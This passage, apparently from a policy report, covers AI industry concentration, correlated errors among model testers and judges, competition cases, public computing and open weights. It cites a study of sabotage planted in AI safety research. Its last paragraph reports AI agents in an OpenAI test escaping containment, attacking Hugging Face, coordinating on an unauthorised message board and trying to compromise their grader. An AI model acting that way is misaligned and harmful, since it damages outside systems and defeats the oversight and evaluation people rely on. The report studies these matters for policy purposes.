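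The two sides are partly discussing different things. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out the markets for chips and cloud computing, where concentration is greatest. According to figures cited by the OECD, in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for graphics processors, the main type of AI chip, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Fast-following also protects customers better than it protects the public from a misused model. A customer loses little by waiting six months for a cheaper equivalent, but a rival that is six months behind might be unable to detect or resist what the leader is doing.

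### Shared suppliers and shared money

Leading developers compete for customers but rent computing from many of the same suppliers, and sometimes from each other. OpenAI has relied mainly on Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave and has also signed contracts with Google and Amazon. Anthropic gets most of its computing from Amazon and Google and has added CoreWeave and SpaceXAI. Meta rents from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave even though it owns about a tenth of the world's AI compute. Google sells computing to these three main rivals and rents some from SpaceX, which owns a fourth rival.

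Anthropic's deal for Colossus is worth up to $15 billion a year to SpaceXAI, Musk's company. The rent can help SpaceXAI build its next data centre, and the contract gives a direct competitor some control over Anthropic's supply of compute. Anthropic would be in a much weaker position if it had no other suppliers.

Most of these suppliers buy from Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia also depends on these buyers. Its five largest customers provided slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter that ended in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Google and Amazon reduce their reliance on Nvidia by designing their own chips, which Anthropic also uses.

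Nvidia has also invested in its customers. In November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic in turn committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft, running on Nvidia's chips, so some of Nvidia's investment can come back to it as sales. In September 2025, under an agreement initially worth $6.3 billion, Nvidia guaranteed that until April 2032 it would pay for any data-centre capacity CoreWeave could not sell to others. This makes it less risky for CoreWeave to build data centres, which it fills with Nvidia's chips. If demand collapsed, Nvidia would lose sales and also have to pay for idle data centres.

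The Herfindahl–Hirschman index treats each firm as separate, so it doesn't account for investment and supply ties between them. A minority stake doesn't give Nvidia or Google control of Anthropic. But a supplier that has invested in a developer has good reason to keep it running, and may therefore be reluctant to cut it off even if it is reckless. A government that wanted to pressure several developers at once could also start with their shared suppliers.

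### How a bust could consolidate the industry

Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI estimates that it consumes most of the operating profits of the large cloud companies that lead it. That spending may not keep growing. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, fears a crash like those that followed the railway booms. He warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* (Brookings, 2026) that dominant firms could absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

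If AI revenue fell short of expectations, developers that depend on new investment would struggle to pay for computing they had already agreed to rent. The companies renting it to them would then lose income, and those that had borrowed heavily might default. Some companies use data centres as collateral, so lenders could end up with large numbers of chips to sell when few buyers had cash. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have profitable businesses besides AI, so they would be in the best position to buy the chips, hire the researchers or take over a developer. The OECD likewise expects companies that own their infrastructure to withstand tighter financing better than smaller rivals.

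An existing supplier and shareholder would be an obvious buyer for a developer facing bankruptcy. If Google bought Anthropic, their combined share of the compute in the table would be 45%, and the index would rise by about 1,000 points to 3,200. Regulators could try to block the purchase, but the alternative might be a bankruptcy that would also remove a competitor.

A bust could also help universities, public laboratories and small developers by making second-hand chips cheap, provided they could afford the electricity. Investors would probably put less pressure on the surviving companies to move quickly. How many companies remained independent would depend largely on who had cash when prices fell.

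## Whether separate developers and testers make the same mistakes

Leading developers share suppliers and investors, and they may also make the same mistakes. The earlier calculation of how often several observers would expose an abuse holds only if the observers fail independently. If they tend to fail on the same problems, extra observers raise the chance of exposure by much less.

### Five testers with a shared blind spot

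Suppose five testers look for flaws in a model and each misses 60% of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that at least one tester finds a given flaw is 1 − 0.6^5, or about 92%. But suppose instead that all five miss the same 40% of flaws, perhaps because they use the same test questions, and that each independently misses a third of the rest. Each tester still misses 60% of all flaws, so no tester's own record would reveal the problem. The chance that at least one finds a given flaw, however, falls to 0.6 × (1 − (1/3)^5), or about 60%.

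| Number of testers | Flaws found if misses are independent | Flaws found with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 64% | 53% |
| 3 | 78% | 58% |
| 5 | 92% | 60% |

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies a general version of this calculation, borrowed from reliability engineering, to AI audits. If a share γ of flaws lies in the testers' shared blind spot and each of k testers misses a share q of the others, a flaw escapes with probability γ + (1 − γ)q^k. Adding testers never brings this below γ. In the example, a thousand testers with the same blind spot would find only 60% of flaws, while two testers with unrelated weaknesses would find 64%. Adding one tester with unrelated weaknesses to the original five would raise the share of flaws found to 76%.

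Software engineers met the same problem decades ago. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs written independently by different people to the same specification, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to similar training, which leads people to make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts of a task. It predicts that the problem will be worse when one family of AI models writes, defends and tests a piece of software.

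Algorithmic monoculture is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on one algorithm. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021, when they showed that an algorithm can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than several noisier, independent ones would. Raghavan has since become less worried, concluding with Hedden in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) that the common objections to monoculture fail or are not decisive. However, that paper is about decisions such as hiring and lending, where critics fear that the same person will be rejected everywhere. Independence is more clearly valuable in safety testing, because one tester who finds a flaw can make up for four who missed it.

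### How often language models share errors

Shared errors are easier to measure in language models than in organisations, because researchers can give many models the same thousands of questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models, and one called HELM, with 71. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a question wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, against 13% for random guessing, and 60% on HELM, against a third for random guessing. Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

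When two models both got a question wrong, they were more likely to give the same answer if they came from the same company or had the same architecture, but so were accurate models from different companies. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces CAPA, a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are that corrects for accuracy. The correction matters because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time agree on most questions. CAPA is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected from unrelated models of the same accuracy. Unrelated models score 0, and a higher score means more similar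 mistakes. CAPA also uses the probability a model gives each answer, so it doesn't treat a near tie as a firm choice. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy, compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

More recent experiments use models as judges that grade or label text, much as an evaluator might. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested whether nine models from seven families could tell if one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer chosen by most of 100 people counted as correct. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single judge, while independent judges with the same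 individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

A standard formula converts such results into an equivalent number of independent judges: n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli's nine judges had a correlation of 0.39, so they were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Human annotators were equivalent to 5.8. The five testers in the invented example have a similar correlation, 0.44, and are equivalent to 1.8, so the example is not extreme.

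Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even more overlap among newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Choosing models from different companies made little difference. Frontier models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, and Google's Gemini models had 0.40 with one another. Pairs of one frontier model and one small open-weight model had only 0.07. These are the results for several panels on the same 400 comparisons:

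| Panel | Error correlation | Equivalent independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Five open-weight models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All eleven | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The first panel was the least independent of the four but still voted most accurately, because its members were individually much more accurate. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the frontier models lost most of their accuracy advantage, but the first panel's errors were just as correlated. Hossain and colleagues could not identify the cause.

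When searching for flaws, how often everybody fails at once matters more than how often the majority is right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics. All of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% expected from the correlations between pairs of models. Seventeen is a small number, and some of these failures could reflect mistakes in the answer key rather than shared blind spots. Still, correlations between pairs can evidently understate how often a whole group fails. In a study that included human auditors, *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), a researcher planted 33 flaws in AI safety experiments. The human auditors collectively missed 16, including two that an AI auditor fully identified.

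### Hard questions or shared blind spots

Models may fail together simply because some questions are hard. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used, but allowed each question its own difficulty. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models fail independently, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, and the similarity appeared only as they added other companies' models for comparison. They concluded that the HELM data were inconclusive. The Hugging Face data did show some monoculture, since models clustered more by origin than by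 skill.

Both Kohli and Hossain et al. partly avoid this problem by measuring difficulty separately from the judges they were comparing. Kohli measured it by how much the human annotators disagreed, and it explained at most about a third of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. Hossain et al. measured it by the open-weight models' results, and controlling for it hardly changed the correlation among frontier judges. Difficulty is therefore part of the explanation but probably not most of it, at least for these judging tasks.

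If testers miss a flaw because it is hard to find, they need more time or better tools, but if they miss it because they all look in the same places, a less skilled tester who looks elsewhere might find it.

### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers use overlapping data and similar architectures and training methods. Many models also learn from the outputs of a few frontier models and can inherit weaknesses from them, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026). Safety methods may also fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines this in theory and recommends more research into techniques that would fail for different reasons from the leading ones.

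Staff who change employers take their assumptions with them, and Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Most developers also use Nvidia's chips, so a security hole in that hardware could expose several of them at once. Both are plausible causes of shared mistakes, but none of these experiments measures how much either contributes.

Developers and testers often rely on the same benchmarks, so they may all miss whatever those benchmarks leave out. Joint testing can also look more independent than it is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that in three joint exercises by an international network of ten AI safety institutes, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that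 it ran a model itself. Such contributions make the questions more varied, but they don't protect against a mistake in how the lead institutes ran or scored the tests.

Developers' control over access creates another shared blind spot for testers. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), developers set the terms whether they invite evaluators or pay them. If a company withholds the same records from every tester, none of them can find a problem that appears only in those records.

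Evaluators who use developers' models for their analysis may carry the developers' errors into their results. In Kim and colleagues' data, AI judges overrated less accurate models, because a judge accepts wrong answers it would have given itself. Goel and colleagues found the same bias when nine models judged the answers of 39, even after they adjusted for accuracy. One of the judges, a large Qwen model from Alibaba, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of those from a larger Llama model from Meta. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Using a rival company's model as the judge removes the family connection, but frontier models from different companies still have errors in common.

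### When separate organisations help anyway

Two organisations can use the same methods and still have different reasons to report what they find. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers' own tests are insufficient because developers don't fully understand the risks of their systems and have misaligned incentives. A tester with the same blind spots as the developer does little to improve that understanding but can still help with the incentive problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise lists freedom from commercial ties to developers as a strength of third-party evaluators, along with their numbers and diversity.

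For example, suppose that a developer and an outside tester use identical tools and find the same 40% of flaws. If the developer discloses only half of what it finds, the public learns about 20% of flaws. If the tester publishes everything, the public learns about 40%, even though the tester found nothing that the developer had missed. The public benefits in this way only if the tester is free to publish, and METR was not entirely free to do so at Anthropic.

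Separate developers also limit how far one executive can spread a secret loyalty, even if their training data is similar. Different motives help much less against an error that nobody can see. If all the developers rely on a safety method that fails in the same way, there may be fewer separate chances of disaster than the urn argument implies, but there may also be no unaffected AI system to help when it fails.

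### Making testers more independent

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions: who controls the auditor, how many technical components the auditor's AI tools share with the system under test, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor with no financial ties to a developer would therefore still score badly if it used the developer's model to analyse logs the developer could edit. When nobody knows whether two systems share a component, the auditor has to assume that they do.

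Testers also need resources that developers can't withdraw. Adan and colleagues studied twelve AI evaluation projects in Africa and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing, funding, data and model access the tests relied on were at most partly independent. Their idea of independence resembles real capacity, but also requires that an evaluator can repeat the work on later models.

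In a group of testers, one could study a model's internals, another could attack it from outside and a third could interview staff and examine records. They could keep some test questions private and write down their findings before comparing notes, so that the first report doesn't influence the others. When AI does the analysis, Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that combining frontier and open-weight models is better than adding another frontier model. People should repeat the most important checks themselves.

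If every tester used different tests, developers would be hard to compare, so some tests have to be standard. Each tester could run a common set and spend the rest of its time on methods it chooses. A more varied group of testers may also raise more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one.

The people commissioning tests can check whether this variety is real by planting known flaws in a system, recording which ones each tester finds, and counting those that every tester misses. They could then hire whichever new tester finds the most of these missed flaws, even if its overall score is lower.

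One check for shared failures between AI tools takes fewer resources and needs no access to a model's internals. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models by compressing their answers to 100 open-ended prompts in pairs. Compressing two models' answers together saves more space when the answers are written in similar patterns. On ten separate benchmarks, the pairs with the least similar writing had about half as much shared failure beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing dissimilar models makes a group of them more reliable.

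## Competition enforcement, public computing and open models

The independence of testers and developers depends on their access to computing and models. Governments can protect that access with competition law, pay for public computing, or encourage developers to publish their models. Competition authorities have examined many of the industry's largest deals since 2023. They have uncovered a good deal about developers' dependence on their suppliers but have barely changed that dependence.

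### The cloud partnerships

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent company Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about their partnerships. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at $13.75 billion, Amazon's in Anthropic at $8 billion and Google's in Anthropic at $2.55 billion. Much of the money came back to the investors as cloud spending. For example, Anthropic had promised to spend at least $4 billion on Amazon's cloud and $3 billion on Google's. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner defaulted, it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself.

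The contracts also gave the investors influence over the developers and information about them. At least one contract barred a developer from releasing a new model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Some cloud companies could see their partners' revenue, model specifications and training methods while building competing models. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that Microsoft could carry on without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data."

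Changing computing suppliers is slow. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, and changes to its public code suggest it was still moving them 17 months later. A developer that uses Amazon's or Google's own chips also has to rewrite software when it leaves. Smaller developers may struggle to get any computing power. In 2023 one cloud company admitted internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. The partnerships that give two developers the resources to compete may therefore prevent other developers from getting those resources.

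The FTC staff did not assess whether any of this was illegal, and they listed areas to watch rather than remedies. Two commissioners partly dissented even from that, as Ferguson (2025) explained in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*. Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later. The study did not require any company to change a contract.

### Microsoft's hold on OpenAI

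Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had more power to intervene, because it can block a deal that gives one company control of another. British law has three levels of control: material influence over a company's policy, the ability to decide that policy (de facto control), and a controlling interest. Moving up a level can count as a new merger.

The CMA opened its review in December 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. The board had given Microsoft less than an hour's notice of the dismissal. Microsoft promptly hired Altman and offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, most of whom threatened to accept, and the board gave way within days. According to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), Microsoft influenced but did not drive these events, since OpenAI's executives and staff also put pressure on the board. However, Altman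 might not have returned without Microsoft's support. A supplier that can offer jobs to a laboratory's entire staff can weaken the board meant to oversee that laboratory.

Microsoft also had a more lasting source of power as OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing. The CMA concluded that this let Microsoft exert "a high degree of influence". Microsoft had held material influence since 2019, but the CMA saw no reason to investigate then because OpenAI sold nothing in Britain, and the legal deadline for reviewing that change had long passed. The CMA could therefore act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control, and in March 2025 it decided that Microsoft had not. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) records that the formal inquiry opened on 4 March, after 15 months of preliminary work, and ended the next day.

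The partnership changed while the CMA was investigating. In December 2023, Microsoft gained the right to send a non-voting observer to OpenAI's board, and it gave up that right in July 2024. In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, and let OpenAI build more capacity with other companies, mainly for research and training. Microsoft remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API, the service that lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models.

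The CMA relied on these changes when it decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. The review may have encouraged the changes, but OpenAI's growing demand for computing was another reason to loosen the terms, and the CMA's publications don't show which mattered more.

The CMA also examined Microsoft's deals with the developers Mistral and Inflection, and Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic, and blocked none of them. Merger law works best when one company buys another in a single transaction, and is poorly suited to cases where a developer becomes more dependent on another company with each new contract.

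### Cloud services and chips

A British investigation of the whole cloud market produced the clearest change in conduct. In July 2025 the CMA's inquiry group found that customers rarely switched providers, and recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA's board instead accepted voluntary commitments, according to Kirkwood (2026) in *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules*. Computer Weekly's *CMA to launch strategic market status investigation into Microsoft* reports that the two companies agreed to reduce or remove egress fees, which customers pay to move their data out of a cloud, and to make it easier to use several clouds together.

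The companies had already begun to make some of these changes, partly by extending European standards to Britain, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions*. Lower fees also do little for a frontier developer that has promised to spend billions with one supplier or written its software for that supplier's chips, though they should help smaller developers and evaluators more.

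Other cloud cases are unfinished. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published in October, proposes strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, and the agency has to decide by 13 February 2027. In June the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds should be "gatekeepers" under the EU's Digital Markets Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. The companies would have six months to comply after a final designation. In the United States, the FTC has asked at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors about its licensing terms and its bundling of AI with other software, according to Sophia's *FTC ramps up scrutiny of Microsoft over AI, cloud practices, questions rivals*.

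Nvidia has faced inquiries in the United States, Britain, the EU, France, South Korea and China. *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025) described them as largely stalled and warned that governments eager to build data centres might lose interest in restraining their main supplier. The US Justice Department has continued its inquiry. According to NDTV's *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, officials have explored whether Nvidia offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors based on technology from Groq, a chip start-up. If it did, a cloud company that bought a competitor's equipment could get fewer chips to rent to developers.

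In a $20 billion deal, Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired the start-up's leaders without buying the company. The Department of Justice is examining whether Nvidia chose this structure to limit antitrust scrutiny, according to IBTimes Australia's *Nvidia Shares Fall 2.4%*. Microsoft had similarly hired Inflection's chief executive and other staff in 2024. Such deals can remove a competitor even though the company still exists, so counting companies would not reveal the loss of competition. The investigation of Nvidia was still open in November 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces DOJ Antitrust Probe As Fallout From Jensen Huang's Exit Widens*, and had led to no lawsuit.

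### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC confirmed on 30 September 2026 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but this is not a competition case. The investigation relies on the agency's authority over unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Keith (2026) reports in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* that it concerns possible harm to consumers rather than the cloud partnerships.

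Two weeks later the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI legal demands for documents about safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Such an inquiry could penalise a company that misled customers about its safeguards, but it could not make a developer less dependent on its cloud supplier.

Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* that the inquiry also extends to METR. METR's records could help the FTC check what developers say about themselves. But answering legal demands burdens a small nonprofit much more than it burdens OpenAI, and developers may hesitate to show an evaluator anything that a regulator could later obtain from it.

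| Case | Question | Change in company conduct |
|---|---|---|
| FTC study of cloud partnerships, 2024–25 | How do the partnerships work? | None required |
| CMA review of Microsoft and OpenAI, 2023–25 | Did Microsoft gain control of OpenAI? | Microsoft gave up its board observer and loosened its exclusivity, perhaps for other reasons |
| CMA cloud investigation, 2023–26 | Is competition between clouds weak? | Amazon and Microsoft agreed to lower egress fees and make clouds work together better |
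| US Justice Department investigation of Nvidia | Has Nvidia abused its position? | None reported |
| FTC inquiry into AI companies, 2026 | Did they treat consumers unfairly or deceive them? | None reported |

### Public computing

A government can buy computers and lend them out instead of regulating private suppliers. The US National AI Research Resource began as a pilot in January 2024, run by the National Science Foundation with other federal agencies. American researchers and teachers can apply for free access by submitting a proposal. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years, but the pilot began with far less and relied partly on donations, including $30 million of support from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft. The pilot therefore gives universities more computing without making them independent of the large suppliers.

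The European Union had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that combine a public supercomputer with technical help, by October 2025. The EU and its member states planned to spend about €10 billion on them and related machines between 2021 and 2027. Start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time, with a fast route for projects that need up to 50,000 chip-hours, enough to run 64 chips for about a month. In February 2025 the European Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips.

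Britain's AI Research Resource is built around Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in July 2025. British researchers and small companies can apply for time on it, and the government has promised the AI Security Institute priority access. Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly equal to one H100. Colossus 1, the data centre that Anthropic rents from SpaceXAI, has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, about 55 times as many.

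A training run takes roughly C/(n × p × u) seconds, where C is the number of arithmetic operations, n is the number of chips, p is each chip's peak speed in operations per second and u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 operations a second, and 40% is a reasonable value for u. A run of 10^26 operations would take about 530 days on the whole of Isambard-AI and 10 days on Colossus 1. Isambard-AI could therefore train a model of this size only by excluding all other users for about a year and a half, not counting the time needed for experiments before a successful run.

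Testing is much more realistic, because the minimum of 64 processors that Mozilla recommends for running Kimi K3 is only about 1% of Isambard-AI. A public evaluator could run several copies at once and still leave most of the machine to others. To run a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic this way, the evaluator would need the developer to supply the weights, as well as computing power.

Britain announced in 2025 that it would expand its public computing resource twentyfold by 2030. That would bring it to roughly 110,000 H100-equivalents, about the size of a European gigafactory. Either could complete the training run above in about a month. A government with such a machine would have to decide whether to divide it among hundreds of users or create another frontier developer. Dividing it would support research and testing without adding to the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found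 in their model that a public developer might help if it were careful enough. But national pride could also lead a public developer to join the race.

### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over who uses it. Researchers can study the model's internals, retrain it and repeat a test years later on the same version. A small country can run it on its own hardware, where no foreign company or government can switch it off. Evaluators can access the model without the developer's permission, and public computing can't give them that access.

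But some open models are more open than others. The FTC staff point out that a developer may publish the weights while keeping the training data and code private, or may legally restrict how the weights are used. Researchers who have only the weights can examine the finished model but can't fully reconstruct how it was trained, which makes it harder to find out whether someone trained it to have a secret loyalty.

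The best open models are several months behind the best closed ones, and further behind on some dangerous skills. They are good for studying how models work and developing tests, but researchers who use them may miss flaws that appear only in the most capable systems. Users of open models also depend on a few companies for new versions. If Moonshot stopped publishing its models, a government that had built services on them could keep using the old versions, but these would gradually fall behind newer systems.

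Many people download open models from Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy for $12.93 billion. Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a fundamental distribution point for AI. Nvidia said Hugging Face would continue to support other companies' chips and clouds. Nvidia could still make models that run best on its own chips easier to find and use, but it could not make published models disappear, because other websites can host the same files.

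The main objection to open weights is that nobody can recall them. When a developer discovers a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can change the safeguards, block a user or withdraw the model. People who have downloaded open weights can keep the flawed version and train it to stop refusing harmful requests, which takes far less computing than the original training. One company's decision to publish therefore exposes everyone to the risk, including countries that would have decided against publishing.

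The danger of publishing weights depends on the model. Publishing the weights of the American models that did best in the browser-hacking tests would have been far more dangerous than publishing Kimi K3's. A developer could delay publication until software companies have fixed the flaws its model can exploit, or let approved researchers study the weights on a secure computer. Secure access provides much of the research benefit with less risk of misuse, but the host can withdraw it, so it gives researchers and small states less independence than published weights do.

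### Training across many sites

Organisations without a large data centre might train open models together, but ordinary training requires extremely fast connections because thousands of chips exchange their results after every small step. In DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for several hundred steps. The sites then combine their changes and start again from the result. In DeepMind's experiments, this cut communication about 500-fold without making the model worse.

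In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model called INTELLECT-1 on computers spread across three continents. The model had 10 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word). By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per weight for each token, which gives a total of 6 × 10^22. A run of 10^26 operations would be about 1,700 times larger.

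Universities or small countries could use distributed training to pool their machines and share control of what they build. However, connecting ten small clusters doesn't create more chips, and the largest developers can connect their much bigger data centres in the same way. Distributed training therefore spreads control mainly among groups that already have a good deal of computing between them. It could also make a common rule harder to enforce, because inspectors looking for one enormous data centre might overlook many ordinary ones.

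### Duties on compute providers

A government could also require cloud companies to serve rival developers on equal terms, as railways and telephone networks have had to serve all customers. This would stop a company such as Google from favouring its own laboratory or a developer it had invested in. FTC staff warned that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access to computing, and quoted an internal complaint that a few large customers were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips at steep discounts.

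Equal terms are hard to define during a shortage. If a supplier has 100,000 chips and three developers each want all of them, a rule against discrimination doesn't determine how to divide them. Suppliers build data centres partly because large customers commit years in advance to paying for them, so a ban on preferential deals could reduce total supply. A guaranteed minimum of computing for smaller developers, universities and evaluators would probably matter more than identical prices. If the rule mostly helped trailing developers catch up with the leader, it might also intensify the race between them.

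The second proposed duty resembles the "know your customer" rules for banks. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models with possible uses in cyberattacks. These checks could help governments notice a developer hiding from oversight or evading export controls. A provider could also stop a dangerous training run faster than a court.

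The ability to refuse or suspend service would give a cloud provider power over its customers. To judge whether a training run is dangerous, the provider would need to know more than the customer's name, perhaps the model's size and purpose. The biggest cloud companies build competing models, so some customers could be giving this information to a rival. If the law punished a provider for serving a dangerous customer but not for refusing a safe one, the provider would have good reason to refuse in doubtful cases. It could also delay a rival by asking for more documents. Since moving to another cloud can take months, even a temporary suspension could cause a developer to lose its place at the frontier, and a provider might win concessions in an unrelated negotiation by threatening one.

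The law could limit this power by dividing the work between providers and a public agency. A provider would check who its customers were, measure how much computing they used, and report large training runs to the agency. Only the agency would see the technical details, and except in a short emergency, only it could order the provider to stop a run. The provider's compliance staff could not share what they learned with its own AI developers. A suspended customer could appeal quickly and keep running its existing products in the meantime. These rules would also reconcile the two duties, because a provider could refuse a paying customer on safety grounds only if the law or the agency required it. The agency would then have power over every developer that rents computing, and would need technical staff and independence from politicians who might want to use that power.

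## Agreements among rival developers to slow down

Developers could also agree to slow down without waiting for a government agency to order it. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, so restraint works much better if several act together. But rivals that agree on how fast to improve their products behave like a cartel, and outsiders can't easily tell a safety pact from a scheme to protect profits.

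In its 2018 Charter, a public statement of principles, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, points out that the Charter doesn't define such a project or explain what counts as close, and leaves open whether OpenAI has made any agreements under the clause.

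OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a qualifying rival and start assisting it, but OpenAI has announced no agreement to do so. In early December 2026, it was still competing with Anthropic, which had the best public model. That isn't necessarily a broken promise, because OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies. Keeping the promise would leave one fewer independent developer and a stronger leader, much as a merger would. When several developers are almost level, it is also unclear who should assist whom.

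### From a staff statement to a White House accord

Anthropic raised the possibility of a joint pause in June 2026. It expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). In July, senior employees of several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

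The same month, OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 AI agents during a test of their hacking skills. The agents escaped their closed test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* adds that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to compromise the system that graded them.

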